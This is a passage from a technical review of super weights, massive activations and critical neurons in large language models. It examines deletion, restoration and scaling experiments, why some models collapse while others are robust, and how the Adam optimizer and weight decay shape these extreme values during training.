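Yu and colleagues describe the accuracy without the super weight as guessing, which is slightly too strong. Random answers would average about 29 per cent on these tests, and the damaged model still scored about 40 on ARC-Easy and SciQ, where guessing gives 25. Its near-total failure was on Lambada, which asks for the last word of a passage and gives no answers to choose from.

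Multiple-choice tests can hide a collapse for the same reason. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* repeated the deletion on OLMo-7B, using the coordinates Yu and colleagues published. Perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024, but accuracy on ARC-Easy fell only from 73.3 to 60.5 per cent. The much smaller OLMo-1B dropped to 27 per cent on the same questions.

Deleting the super weight differs from zeroing the activations. In Llama-7B, it lowered the massive activation by only 75 per cent. A single weight also feeds only one channel, so in LLaMA-3.2-1B, where Mao and colleagues traced the spike to one column of the down-projection, removing one entry of that column would leave the other spike channels unchanged.

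Averages from LLaMA2-7B give an estimate of the effect on the next block. If the larger spike channel falls to a quarter of 2,556.8 and the smaller one stays at −1,507.0, the block receives 25.0 and −58.9 after RMSNorm (ignoring the learned factors), instead of the usual 55.1 and −32.5. The fixed signal is still much larger than the ordinary channels, but its direction shifts by about 37 degrees.

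Yu and colleagues expected the attention sinks to disappear when they removed the super weight, but the sinks persisted even though the model no longer worked. The other large channel may be enough to attract the attention. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues ablated every spike channel of the first token at once, the sinks disappeared.

### Restoring the activation

Restoring the massive activation raised the average accuracy from 35.14 to 50.09 per cent, recovering about 43 per cent of the accuracy lost by deleting the super weight. (The paper's text gives 42 per cent, based on a slightly different average of 49.94.) Yu and colleagues conclude that the activation accounts for only part of the super weight's influence.

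The true recovery may be lower, because the restored scores on HellaSwag and Winogrande match the intact model's to the second decimal place. The restored model's perplexity on Wikipedia is still 721, so a copying error seems more likely than a full recovery on those two tests. Without them, the recovery is about 31 per cent.

The recovery looks even smaller when measured by perplexity. On WikiText-2, the restoration closes about 41 per cent of the gap in perplexity but only about 10 per cent of the gap in log perplexity, which training minimizes. The results on C4 are nearly the same.

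Something other than the restored value must therefore be causing most of the damage, and the arithmetic of the down-projection shows where to look for it. The super weight W joins intermediate entry 7,003 to channel 3,968, so deleting it changes only that channel in the block's output. At token i, the change is

change = −Xᵢ · W

where Xᵢ is the value of entry 7,003 at that token. Restoring the original value at the spike token undoes the change there completely. The hidden state can then differ from the intact model's only in channel 3,968 at the other tokens, so the remaining damage has to start there.

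A second spike token could explain the missing 57 per cent. Yu and colleagues describe a single super activation in Llama-7B, but its successor, LLaMA2-7B, has two spike tokens. If Llama-7B also has two, and the restoration covered only the first, then the second massive activation stayed at a fraction of its normal size. In that case, the account by Sun and colleagues would not need to change.

Alternatively, the deletion may harm the model through its effect on ordinary tokens. Entry 7,003 is small at most tokens but not exactly zero, so the deletion shifts channel 3,968 slightly at all of them. Yu and colleagues designed the experiment with this possibility in mind, and they point out that a super weight should influence the same channel at every token. If these shifts matter, the super weight has some function besides producing the spike. The obvious test is to measure the shifts, because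 a shift much smaller than the channel's normal variation could hardly ruin the model.

Restoring channel 3,968 at the second spike token, and then at the rest, would decide between the two. Restoring it at every token must return the model exactly to its intact state, so the only unknown is which tokens bring the performance back.

An inexact replacement is a less likely explanation. If Yu and colleagues put back a typical value instead of the exact one for each text, the first token would have been off by a few per cent, and the mean ablation suggests that errors of that size are harmless.

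The 43 and 31 per cent figures are not the activation's share of the effect, because the effects of separate changes need not add up. Suppose a model fails if its spike is missing at either the first token or the first full stop. If both spikes are removed, restoring only one would recover nothing, though each is essential. Restoration tests whether a part is sufficient to repair the damage, while deletion tests whether it is necessary. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) finds in theory, and in a trained network, that the two tests can give conflicting results for the same site.

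### The shift towards stopwords

Yu and colleagues also measured how deleting the super weight from Llama-7B changed the words it predicted. Over 500 prompts from Lambada, the probability of "the" roughly doubled, that of the full stop rose fivefold and that of the comma tenfold, while words with more meaning became two to three times less likely. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model assigned "cold" a probability of 81.4 per cent, but without the super weight its top choice was "the", at 9.0 per cent. They found the same shift in Mistral-7B and OLMo-7B.

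They infer that super weights suppress stopwords, the common words and punctuation marks that carry little meaning. In its summary of the research, Apple, where most of the team works, describes the super weight as biasing the model away from them.

The observation is solid, but the experiment lacks a comparison needed to support the inference. A model that can no longer use the context can rely on little except how common each token is, and the most common tokens are stopwords. Any damage that stops a model from using its context might produce the same shift. The low confidence in "the" fits this reading, since a model that had only lost a mechanism for suppressing stopwords might be expected to predict them confidently. Showing a specific effect would require damaging the model equally badly in some other way and finding a smaller shift.

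### Turning the weight up

Yu and colleagues also multiplied the super weight by factors from 0 to 3. In each of four models, some factor raised the average accuracy over the same seven tests. The gain was 0.39 points in Llama-7B, 0.10 in Llama-13B, 0.06 in Llama-30B and 0.04 in Mistral-7B. In 4-bit versions of the Llama models, the gains ranged from 0.04 to 1.35 points.

They call this trend small but consistent. However, they chose the factor for each model by its accuracy on the same tests they report, and the candidates included a factor of 1, which leaves the model unchanged. The best factor can therefore never score below the original model, and noise alone would produce a small gain in every model. The largest improvement, 1.1 points on Winogrande for Llama-7B, is about 14 of 1,267 questions.

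RMSNorm is a reason to expect that amplifying the super weight has little effect. If three quarters of the activation comes from the super weight, tripling the weight makes the activation 2.5 times larger. With the LLaMA2-7B averages, the block would receive 62.3 and −14.7 in the two spike channels after RMSNorm, compared with 55.1 and −32.5 normally. This rotates the block's input by about 17 degrees, less than half the rotation from deleting the weight.

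Shi and colleagues report small gains from the opposite change, weakening the attention sink, and losses from removing it completely. The gains in both directions are small, and each comes from a setting picked for its score, so they are weak evidence that either change improves on the trained value.

### Massive weights

Yu and colleagues deleted a single weight from the down-projection. Oh, Shin and Oh (2024), in *House of Cards*, zeroed whole rows of the two matrices before it, the gate and the up-projection. To choose the rows, they gave each model its start-of-text marker and found the k intermediate entries with the largest values in the step-up block. They called the matching rows of both matrices the "top-k massive weights". For k = 5 in Llama-3-8B, that is 2 × 5 × 4,096 = 40,960 weights, about 0.0005 per cent of the model. Zeroing these rows sets the five entries to zero at every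 token, which removes their contribution to every channel they write to.

They also kept the top five rows and zeroed all the others in the same two matrices, which removes several thousand times as many weights as zeroing the top five. The table gives average perplexity over WikiText, C4 and PG-19, and average accuracy over the five sets of questions that Sun and colleagues used.

| Model | Perplexity: intact | Top five zeroed | Only top five kept | Accuracy: intact | Top five zeroed | Only top five kept |
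|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 8.22 | 122.74 | 20.95 | 73.0 | 39.4 | 71.0 |
| Llama-3-70B | 5.43 | 7,707.05 | 6.89 | 80.1 | 38.9 | 59.4 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 3.61 | 1,134.77 | 5.81 | 81.3 | 38.1 | 76.4 |

The second attack is close to a restoration test for the step-up block, because it removes nearly everything from the block except the spike. Llama-3-8B lost only 2 points of accuracy. Keeping a single row was nearly enough in Llama models of up to 13 billion weights, while the larger ones needed about 30 rows. So the spike seems to be most of what this block contributes in the smaller models.

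Oh and colleagues conclude more broadly that pre-training concentrates learning on the massive weights. The experiment doesn't support this, because both attacks alter only one of Llama-3-8B's 32 feed-forward blocks. The other 31 keep all their weights, which the model evidently needs too.

Their results again depend heavily on the measure used. With only the top five rows kept, Llama-3-70B predicted text nearly as well as before, but its accuracy on ARC-Easy fell from 85.8 to 45.9 per cent. The opposite happened in OLMo-7B, where perplexity became far worse but accuracy on the same test stayed mostly intact. Google's Gemma-2 models kept almost all their accuracy even when Oh and colleagues zeroed many of these rows.

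Oh and colleagues then tried to remove the dependence through training. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B for 579 steps with LoRA and DoRA, two standard methods that freeze the original weights and train small added matrices. During training they randomly zeroed massive weights, with a probability that started at 0.8 and fell steadily to 0, a procedure they called MacDrop. Afterwards they zeroed the top three massive rows and measured accuracy on the five question sets.

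| Model and method | Ordinary fine-tuning, then zeroed | MacDrop, then zeroed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, LoRA | 40.4 | 47.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, DoRA | 40.3 | 72.7 |
| Mistral-7B, LoRA | 55.9 | 67.2 |
| Mistral-7B, DoRA | 56.4 | 73.3 |

With DoRA, Llama-3-8B kept most of the 76.4 per cent it scored before the attack. A short round of training was thus enough for the model to manage almost without rows it had depended on, much as BERT recovered when Kovaleva and colleagues removed its outlier channels before fine-tuning. The result with LoRA was far weaker, so the repair depends on how the training is done. Accuracy alone also doesn't show what the added matrices learned. They may have changed the later layers so that they no longer need the spike, or they may have rebuilt the spike from other rows, in which case the model still depends on it. Measuring the massive activations in the fine-tuned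 models after the attack would show which happened.

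## Models in which removal does little, and other small sets of critical neurons

MacDrop trained two models to depend much less on the spike, but some models barely depend on it to begin with. Most of the removal experiments used Llama models and their close relatives. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) repeated the zeroing test on a wider range of models.

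They checked 18 pretrained models against the thresholds of 100 and 1,000 and found massive activations in all but OLMo-2-7B. They zeroed these activations in the other 17 models, using the same method as Sun and colleagues. The table gives perplexity on WikiText for 14 of these models, with the start-of-text marker included.

| Model | Intact | Massive activations zeroed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 6.40 | 2.76 × 10²⁴ |
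| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 4.99 | 26,200,000 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 |
| OLMo-7B 0724 | 7.14 | 15,550 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.07 | 6,249 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 6.88 | 172 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 102 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 9.79 | 10.21 |
| Phi-4-14B | 6.08 | 6.23 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 |

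In the remaining three, GPT-2, Phi-2 and OPT-6.7B, perplexity changed by no more than half a per cent on any of three collections of text. So zeroing wrecked six models, seriously damaged three and made little difference to eight. Gemma-7B's perplexity after zeroing corresponds to a loss of about 56 per token. Giving equal probability to all of Gemma's roughly 256,000 tokens would produce a loss of 12.5, so the damaged model was extremely confident in wrong tokens.

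It is hard to predict which models will collapse. All six models that collapsed have gated feed-forward blocks, and of the five models without a gate, only Falcon-7B got much worse. But Phi-4 and Gemma-3-12B also have gates and were barely affected. Within the Gemma 3 family, the smallest and largest models hardly changed, while the perplexity of the middle one rose 25-fold. The size of the spike doesn't predict collapse either, since the Gemma 3 models, including the two that hardly changed, have activations too large for 16-bit numbers.

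Owen and colleagues found no clear indicator of how much a model degrades when its massive activations are zeroed, only a weak pattern. Models tend to degrade more if these activations jump in the first few layers, stay level and drop at the end. LLaMA2-7B is the typical case. In Falcon-2-11B, the activations climb in several steps through the middle layers, and zeroing them does little.

The test could give this pattern even if the later layers of all these models need the spike equally. In LLaMA2-7B, one block writes the whole value, so zeroing it once removes it for good. In a model that builds the value up over many layers, zeroing it where it first passes the threshold removes only what has accumulated by then, and later blocks can add the rest. Phi-2 and OPT build up their massive activations gradually, and in Gemma-3-1B, 4B and 12B the values keep growing with depth. But regrowth can't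 fully explain the pattern, because removal still badly hurts Gemma-3-4B. Zeroing the same values again at every later layer would show how much of the apparent robustness is real.

Li's clamping experiment broke GPT-2 small. Since zeroing the massive activations alone had little effect on GPT-2, the damage probably came from also clamping the ordinary tokens, or from clamping at every layer, which keeps the massive activations from regrowing.

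Owen and colleagues also extended the earlier mean ablation to 17 models. Replacing the massive activations with their averages changed perplexity on WikiText by no more than 0.02 in any model. However, their inputs began with the start-of-text marker, so the average at the first token equals the value it replaces. The result is informative only for spikes at later tokens, which were averaged separately. Without the marker, their short test sentence produced no massive activations in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-2B or Gemma-2-9B.

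### Five models and the wrong weights

*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* reports a similar test on single weights in ten models. For five of them, the coordinates came from Yu and colleagues, and zeroing those weights severely damaged every model. OLMo-7B collapsed, as described earlier. Perplexity rose from 13.09 to 47,951 in OLMo-1B, a factor of 3,663, and from 9.48 to 3,543 in Phi-3-mini, and it became infinite in Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B.

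In the other five models (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it), perplexity changed by less than 0.2 per cent and accuracy by less than half a point. The abstract presents this as evidence that the collapse "does not universally apply to all LLMs".

The evidence doesn't support that, because the two halves of the experiment chose which weights to remove in different ways. Nobody had published coordinates for the second five models, so the experiment removed the two largest weights in each. Removing 7,000 large weights had little effect on Llama-7B, so a model that still works after losing two may have a super weight elsewhere. The appendix makes a narrower claim, which is correct, that weight size alone does not identify super weights. The largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B are about 1.20, compared with 0.83 in OLMo-1B, yet removing them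 is harmless.

Yu and colleagues' search method needs only one run on one prompt, so it would be easy to repeat on these five models. In Llama-3.2-1B, the search could start at intermediate entry 1417 of the step-up block, where Mao and colleagues traced the model's spike.

The source of the OLMo coordinates is also unclear. According to the methods section, they were chosen by weight size, but the results table attributes them to Yu and colleagues. If both are right, selecting by size and selecting by spikes give the same weights in OLMo.

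### Positions that recur in every text

Yu and colleagues searched with a single prompt, so a different text might have identified other weights. The replication tested this by running OLMo-1B on 1,000 random samples of WikiText-2 and recording which positions in the down-projections produced the largest activation spikes. (Its introduction gives the number of samples as 20, but the results are for 1,000.) Nine positions appeared for all 1,000 samples. The next most frequent appeared for 63.3 per cent, and only 58 positions appeared at all. The set had stabilised after about 100 samples.

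That is good evidence that the spikes depend on the weights and hardly at all on the text, at least for encyclopedia articles. It is weaker evidence about super weights, because a position can produce a large value in every text without the model needing that value. The nine positions lie in layers 1 to 12 of a 16-layer model, while Yu and colleagues' directory lists two super weights for OLMo-1B, both in layer 1. The replication also zeroed two weights. The other seven positions may or may not be critical.

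In mixture-of-experts models, the choice of prompt seems to matter more. Wesel (2025), in *Language models are getting harder to kill*, adapted the search to record spikes for each expert separately. Some spikes appeared only with the prompt Yu and colleagues had used and disappeared when he averaged over 100 varied prompts. All four models he tested had candidate super weights, but only Qwen3-MoE stopped writing coherent text when he zeroed them.

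This is a post on a company's blog, with no outside review, so it is best treated as a lead. The result is more interesting than those for the five dense models above because the candidates here were chosen by their spikes. But Wesel also found that the spikes survived the removal. Large values remained at the input or the output of the down-projection, though no longer at both, and he suspects they originate elsewhere. If so, the three robust models lost a few weights but kept their extreme values, and we again learn little from the test about what would happen without those values. He suggests that the way Alibaba balanced the load between experts in training made Qwen3-MoE fragile, and he notes that checking this would take expensive training runs.

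### Training only the largest weights

*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* reports that super weights, despite their apparent importance, are a poor choice of weights to adjust when adapting a model to a new task. The experiment trained only the k largest weights of OLMo-1B, keeping the rest frozen, for three passes over the questions in ARC-Easy. It then measured accuracy on new questions from the same set, where guessing gives 25 per cent.

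| Weights trained in OLMo-1B | Number | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60.65 |
| Largest | 100 | 25.30 |
| Largest | 4,096 | 26.30 |
| Largest, with their neighbours in the matrix | about 36,900 | 25.59 |
| Random positions in the down-projections | 4,096 | 64.18 |
| LoRA on the down-projections | 1.31 million | 68.77 |

OLMo-7B fell from 73.3 to about 26 per cent in the same way. The control with random positions shows that training a sparse scatter of weights can work, so the collapse depends at least partly on which weights are in the set. The control covers only one random draw in one model, but the gap of 38 points is large enough that another draw is unlikely to close it.

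It is less clear that the super weights are the cause. OLMo-1B has two known super weights, so at least 98 of the 100 trained weights, and at least 4,094 of the 4,096, were large but not known super weights. The experiment compares large weights with random ones, so it can't separate the effect of the super weights from that of the other large weights. Training the 4,096 largest weights with the two super weights frozen would do that.

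The explanation offered for the collapse also has a gap. One appendix describes a feedback loop in which a large weight produces a large activation, a large gradient and then a large update. But according to another appendix, adaptive optimizers, which scale each weight's step by the size of its recent gradients, keep updates small at exactly these positions. The experiments used such an optimizer, AdamW. The trained weights changed by only 8 per cent of their size on average, and by at most 31 per cent.

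### Critical neurons in language models

Other researchers have looked for fragile parts without assuming they are weights or spikes. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, searched 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights for the smallest set of neurons whose removal ruins the model. They appear to use "neuron" to mean one output of one of the model's matrices. In a down-projection, that is one channel of what the block adds to the residual stream at every token.

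Their search has two stages. They add random noise to the vectors that enter the model, 100 times over, and score each neuron s by how far its activation moves:

importance(s) = average of |activation without noise − activation with noise|

They then set the neurons to zero in order of importance, adding one each time, until perplexity on a 30-token Wikipedia passage had risen tenfold. The neurons zeroed by that point are the critical set. The damage also appeared on 1,000 other passages and on a second collection of text.

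The critical sets contained between 3 and 45 neurons. Removing three neurons raised perplexity from 10.23 to 22,400 in Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and from 9.98 to 6 × 10²¹ in Gemma-7B. In Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, 45 neurons had to be removed to reach the threshold of a tenfold increase, and perplexity rose only from 7.40 to 101. When Qin and colleagues raised the threshold to a hundredfold, removing even 1,000 neurons was not enough in that model. Most of the critical neurons were in the down-projections of the earliest and latest layers.

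(The claim that these are 3 neurons out of 1.1 billion needs care. By the same count, four neurons are 6.43 in every hundred million in Llama-3.2-1B, which gives the model about 62 million neurons. With about 1.2 billion weights, that is some 20 weights per neuron, whereas a single output of a down-projection has thousands. The total must include something else, perhaps every token separately.)

These results help us understand the five models that had seemed unaffected by removal. The table compares perplexity before and after three interventions, with the number of critical neurons in brackets. The texts and settings differ, so only the change within each cell is meaningful.

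| Model | Two largest weights zeroed | Massive activations zeroed | Critical neurons zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11.96 → 11.96 | 9.07 → 6,249 | 17.74 → 1,580,000 (4) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.51 → 9.51 | 7.26 → 18,441 | 13.36 → 379,000 (4) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 12.21 → 12.21 | no test | 12.37 → 401 (11) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8.92 → 8.92 | no test | no test |
| Gemma-2-9B | 24.08 → 24.04 | 6.38 → 7.09 | no test |

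The critical-neuron tests used the instruction-tuned versions of the two Llama-3.2 models. Three of the five models are clearly fragile. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is probably fragile too, because removing three neurons ruined a model that DeepSeek built from Llama-3.1-8B. Gemma-2-9B is the only one with positive evidence of robustness. That evidence agrees with the finding by Oh and colleagues that Gemma-2 models kept almost all their accuracy after losing their massive weights.

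### Do the critical sets contain the super weights?

Qin and colleagues write that the location of their neurons agrees with Yu and colleagues, but they print no neuron indices, so readers can't check the overlap directly. There are two good reasons to expect it. A block's output in a spike channel includes the massive activation, so zeroing that output removes the activation along with whatever else the block writes there. The importance score also favours neurons with massive activations, because if strong input noise stops such an activation from forming, the neuron's value changes by thousands, while an ordinary neuron's changes by a fraction.

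The vision-language models in *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) are the closest match. These models answer questions about images by feeding a processed image into a language model. Lu and colleagues ranked neurons by how strongly they respond to 300 images from each of ten categories, then masked them one after another. They counted a collapse when a single step raised perplexity at least tenfold and the CLIP score, which measures how well a text matches an image, was 22 or lower.

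In LLaVA-1.5-7B, removing four down-projection neurons, the same four for every category, raised perplexity from between 2 and 3 to more than 10,000. Two of the neurons are in layer 1 and two in layer 30, counted from 0. Removing five gate neurons, three in layer 1 and two in layer 30, had the same effect. Lu and colleagues don't print indices either, but the four down-projection neurons almost certainly correspond to the spike channels. The language model inside LLaVA-1.5-7B is a fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B, which has two spike channels, a step-up block in layer 1 and a step-down block in layer 30 by the same count. Two channels in each of those two blocks would account for the four neurons.

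The other model, InstructBLIP, needed between 1,000 and 14,400 down-projection neurons, depending on the category of image. Lu and colleagues conclude that it is more robust. However, its language model is a fine-tuned version of the original Llama-7B, which collapses when it loses a single weight. The difference may come from how they ranked the neurons. They used the size of the activation alone for LLaVA, but for InstructBLIP they multiplied the size by the gradient, which measures how much the loss changes when the activation changes slightly. Normalization makes that gradient small at a spike, because a small change to a huge value hardly alters the rescaled vector. The InstructBLIP ranking may therefore have placed the spike channels very low. Ranking its neurons by size alone would be an easy way to test this.

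### Why the collapse is sudden

Qin and colleagues also zeroed every subset of the four critical neurons in each of two Llama-3.2 models. The 1B model's perplexity started at 17.9 and stayed below 25 when any three of the four were zeroed. The 3B model's started at 13.5 and stayed at or below 30.2. Zeroing all four raised perplexity to more than 1.5 million in the 1B model and about 387,000 in the 3B model. Qin and colleagues interpret this as a tightly coupled circuit in which the neurons compensate for each other.

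If the neurons are spike channels, RMSNorm gives a simpler explanation. In the LLaMA2-7B example, zeroing the larger spike value lowers the RMSNorm denominator from 46.4 to 23.6, and the token's ordinary channels stay close to zero after normalization. Zeroing both spike values lowers it to 0.5, and the ordinary channels enter the next block with much larger values. The large change therefore comes from removing the last remaining spike channel, whichever one that is. This explanation can't hold for every model, because Mistral-7B collapses when one weight that feeds one channel is removed.

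A second experiment supports part of this explanation. Qin and colleagues multiplied the seven critical neurons of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct by various factors.

| Factor | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 1 (intact) | 5.54 |
| 0.8 | 5.52 |
| 0.5 | 6.09 |
| 0.3 | 2,194 |
| 0 | 3,850,230 |
| −1 | 25.81 |
| −5 | 189 |
| 5 | 1,296 |

Reversing the sign of the values is far less harmful than deleting them. A reversed spike gives later blocks the wrong fixed vector but still keeps the token's ordinary channels small. This suggests that most of the damage from zeroing comes from losing that shrinkage, which zeroing alone can't show because it removes both the vector and the shrinkage. But this explanation doesn't account for the model's failure when the values were scaled to 30 per cent of their usual size, since a spike of that size should still dominate its token's vector. The seven neurons may sit in several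 blocks whose outputs have to cancel each other, in which case scaling them together has effects that this explanation ignores.

The table also weakens the case that the super weights caused the failed training experiment in OLMo. If Llama-3.3-70B tolerates a halving of its critical neurons, an 8 per cent change to a super weight seems unlikely to ruin a model by itself.

Qin and colleagues say they ruled out that their neurons are merely outliers in scale, because the collapse was the same in 16-bit, 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic. This rules out rounding errors and overflow as the cause. But deleting a value of several thousand has the same effect in any precision, so the neurons could still overlap with massive activations.

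### Controls for sets chosen by damage

Both searches keep removing neurons until the model fails, so removing any set they return must damage the model. Any network fails if it loses enough neurons, so finding such a set in all 21 models is not in itself a discovery. The sets' small size could be surprising, but judging that requires knowing how much damage other sets of the same size do.

Qin and colleagues made several such comparisons. In three models of about 70 billion weights, masking up to 1,000 randomly chosen neurons raised perplexity only gradually, and so did masking the 1,000 with the largest activations or gradients. The activation result is odd, because Lu and colleagues found the four neurons in LLaVA by ranking neurons by activation size. Averaging over many tokens may explain the difference, since it would hide a value that is large at only one token. In smaller models,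 Qin and colleagues masked random neurons in the up-projection, the gate and the attention blocks. These are mostly the wrong controls, because a set of down-projection neurons from the earliest and latest layers needs to be compared with other down-projection neurons from the same layers.

Averages over random draws can also mislead. Masking 1,000 random up-projection neurons in Llama-3.2-1B raised perplexity from 17.9 to an average of 113, with a standard deviation of 191 over 100 draws. Perplexity can't fall far below 17.9, so a few draws must have been very damaging while most did little, perhaps because those few included an entry that feeds the spike. For the gate, the results listed as random masking are the same as those given elsewhere for masking the most important neurons, so at least one of the two tables is wrong. Lu and colleagues mention random controls with negligible effect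 but give no numbers.

Even a random set of neurons from the right place would be a weak control, because zeroing ordinary channels is a much smaller change than zeroing spike channels. The earlier removal experiments had the same problem. Mean ablation of the critical neurons, with a separate average for each token position, would be more useful. If the model recovered, the neurons would be acting as constants, even though zeroing them makes the model collapse.

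Researchers who study hubs avoid part of this problem by choosing nodes based on their connections before measuring the damage from removing them. If nodes are chosen because removing them does damage, that damage can't also be evidence that they are hubs.

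## How training produces them

The removal experiments all started from finished models. To learn where extreme values come from, researchers have trained models under altered conditions and tracked others during training. They have proposed several causes: the optimizer (the rule that turns errors into changes to the weights), weight decay, the training signals that reach the first token through attention, and the uneven frequency of words.

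### Why Adam favours particular channels

At each training step the computer works out the gradient g of the loss for every weight. The simplest optimizer, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), subtracts η·g from the weight, where η is the learning rate. Most language models use Adam or its variant AdamW instead. Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of its square:

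m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − η · m / √v

Adam divides a running average of each weight's gradient by √v, where v is a running average of the squared gradient. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator and correct both averages for starting at zero.) Because of this division, a weight with small but steady gradients moves about as fast as one with large steady gradients.

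This makes the result depend on the choice of axes. Suppose two weights have gradients of 3 and 4. SGD moves them in the ratio 3 to 4, directly against the gradient. Adam's first step divides each gradient by its own size, so both weights move by the same amount. Now rotate the axes so that one of them points along the gradient, which then has the entries 5 and 0. Adam moves only along that axis, 8 degrees away from its step with the original axes, although the problem is the same. Caples and Neuhaus's forum post *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer* describes the same effect for a whole network. If you rotate the parameters, train, and undo the rotation, SGD gives the same model as training without the rotation, but Adam gives a different one.

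The transformer architecture has almost no preferred axes. Every block reads the residual stream through a matrix and writes to it through another, so rotating the stream and adjusting the matrices to match would give the same outputs. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) argues from this that a large feature should spread over all the channels. In the LLaMA2-7B example, a spike of length 2,968, spread evenly, would have a magnitude of about 46 in each of 4,096 channels, but the real model puts nearly all of it into two.

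To find out why, they trained a model with 200 million weights and 1,280 channels. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 channels reached values above 6. As a measure that needs no threshold, they used the kurtosis of each token's vector:

kurtosis = average of (xⱼ − μ)⁴ / (average of (xⱼ − μ)²)²

The averages run over the channels j, and μ is the vector's mean. A vector pointing in a random direction has a kurtosis of about 3, and a few extreme entries push it far higher. The kurtosis of the model's vectors was far above 3, and rotating them at random reduced it to almost exactly 3.

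To test whether LayerNorm caused the extreme values, Elhage and colleagues replaced its separate scales with a single scale for all channels, but the extreme values remained. Some researchers had suggested rounding errors, which depend on the axes, but rotating the finished model barely changed its loss, and models trained with built-in rotations learned as well as the original. When every block used the same rotation, the extreme values disappeared from the residual stream but remained in the rotated copy that the blocks worked on. When each block had its own rotation, they almost disappeared there too. The extreme values therefore line up with the axes in which the blocks store their weights, and they need many blocks to share those axes. Elhage and colleagues tentatively blame Adam, the strongest remaining axis-dependent operation.

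Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, compared optimizers on GPT-2-type models. Kurtosis was about 140 with Adam, 70 with RMSProp, which keeps only the average of squared gradients, and 3 with SGD. But the SGD model also had the highest perplexity, so it may lack outliers partly because it learned less. Their new optimizer, OrthoAdam, rotates the gradients with a fixed matrix, computes Adam's averages on the rotated gradients, and rotates the result back before changing the weights. They report that this removes the outliers with no loss of performance, so weaker learning would not explain their absence. Their headline result, a drop in kurtosis from 1,657 to 3.1, comes from models that also had a modified softmax, but the modified softmax alone did not remove the outliers. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* cites a larger model, with 1.4 billion weights,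 that Park and colleagues trained on a trillion tokens using an optimizer that does not favour particular axes. The usual outliers did not appear.

These experiments are good evidence that Adam determines how extreme values are distributed over channels. They are weaker evidence about whether a model has a long, fixed vector at its first token, because multiplying every entry of a vector by 1,000 leaves its kurtosis unchanged. A model trained with OrthoAdam could have a first-token vector as long as LLaMA2-7B's but spread over all the channels, with a kurtosis of about 3. No single value would be a thousand times the median, but RMSNorm would still turn the vector into a nearly constant input. Measuring the length of the first token's vector in such a model would show whether OrthoAdam removes the spike or only spreads it over the channels.

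### From birth to consolidation

*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* follows individual channels through training. The researchers trained three models from scratch, with 51, 203 and 380 million weights, on 0.2 to 2 billion tokens. They also analysed models from the public Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and about 150 checkpoints each. Small models rarely reach the usual thresholds of 100 and 1,000, so the paper defines a massive activation as the largest value at the sink token, in the layer where that value stands out most.

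Chance seems to determine which channels rank highest. Three copies of Pythia-410M that differ only in their random seed have no channel in common among their top three, so no particular channel seems inherently suited to be a hub. Within a run, the ranking settles early. In the main copy, channels 357, 130 and 966 held the top three ranks from about step 4,000 to the end of training at step 143,000. In the 51-million-weight model, the top channel changed from 221 to 308 to 207 before settling at about step 5,000.

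How the winners then grow depends on a contest between Adam and weight decay, a standard addition that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. AdamW combines them as

w ← w − η(u + λw)

where u is Adam's rescaled gradient, m/√v, and λ sets the strength of the decay. Let w now stand for all the weights that write to one channel. Their length grows when

G = −(w · u) / |w|² > λ

In Pythia, λ is 0.01. G for the large channels was only about 0.0001 when computed from raw gradients, far too small to offset the decay. With Adam's rescaling it rose above 0.01, while G for randomly chosen channels stayed near zero. So the large channels depend on Adam both for their position and for staying large.

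The paper's experiments show that Adam drives the growth and weight decay opposes it, so the phrase "weight-decay-driven growth" in its subtitle is misleading. The researchers resumed training the 51-million-weight model from near its peak for 8,000 steps. The median activation kept rising without decay, but with decay it fell by 11 per cent at a constant learning rate and by 18 per cent on the normal downward schedule. The massive activation was noisier, and at a constant learning rate it levelled off instead of falling.

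They also trained with four values of the decay strength λ between 0.05 and 0.4. Stronger decay made the massive activation peak earlier and lower. The peak's height was roughly proportional to 1/√λ, so quadrupling λ roughly halved it. With no decay, no peak appeared during the training they observed.

This rule follows from a simple balance, in which growth stops when G falls to λ. If G is proportional to 1/m², where m is the size of the activation, then at the peak 1/m² is proportional to λ, and so m is proportional to 1/√λ. The researchers chose the exponent 2 to fit their results, so the match is not an independent test. But the same assumption also implies that, while decay is negligible and m is proportional to |w|, the length |w| should grow at a rate proportional to 1/|w|, and so as the square root of time. They measured this square-root growth before the peak.

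The balance does not explain the later decline. At λ = 0.1, the activation fell while the length of the weights feeding it rose from 10.8 to 11.5. Activation per unit of weight length fell from 4.2 to 3.2, and the researchers do not know why.

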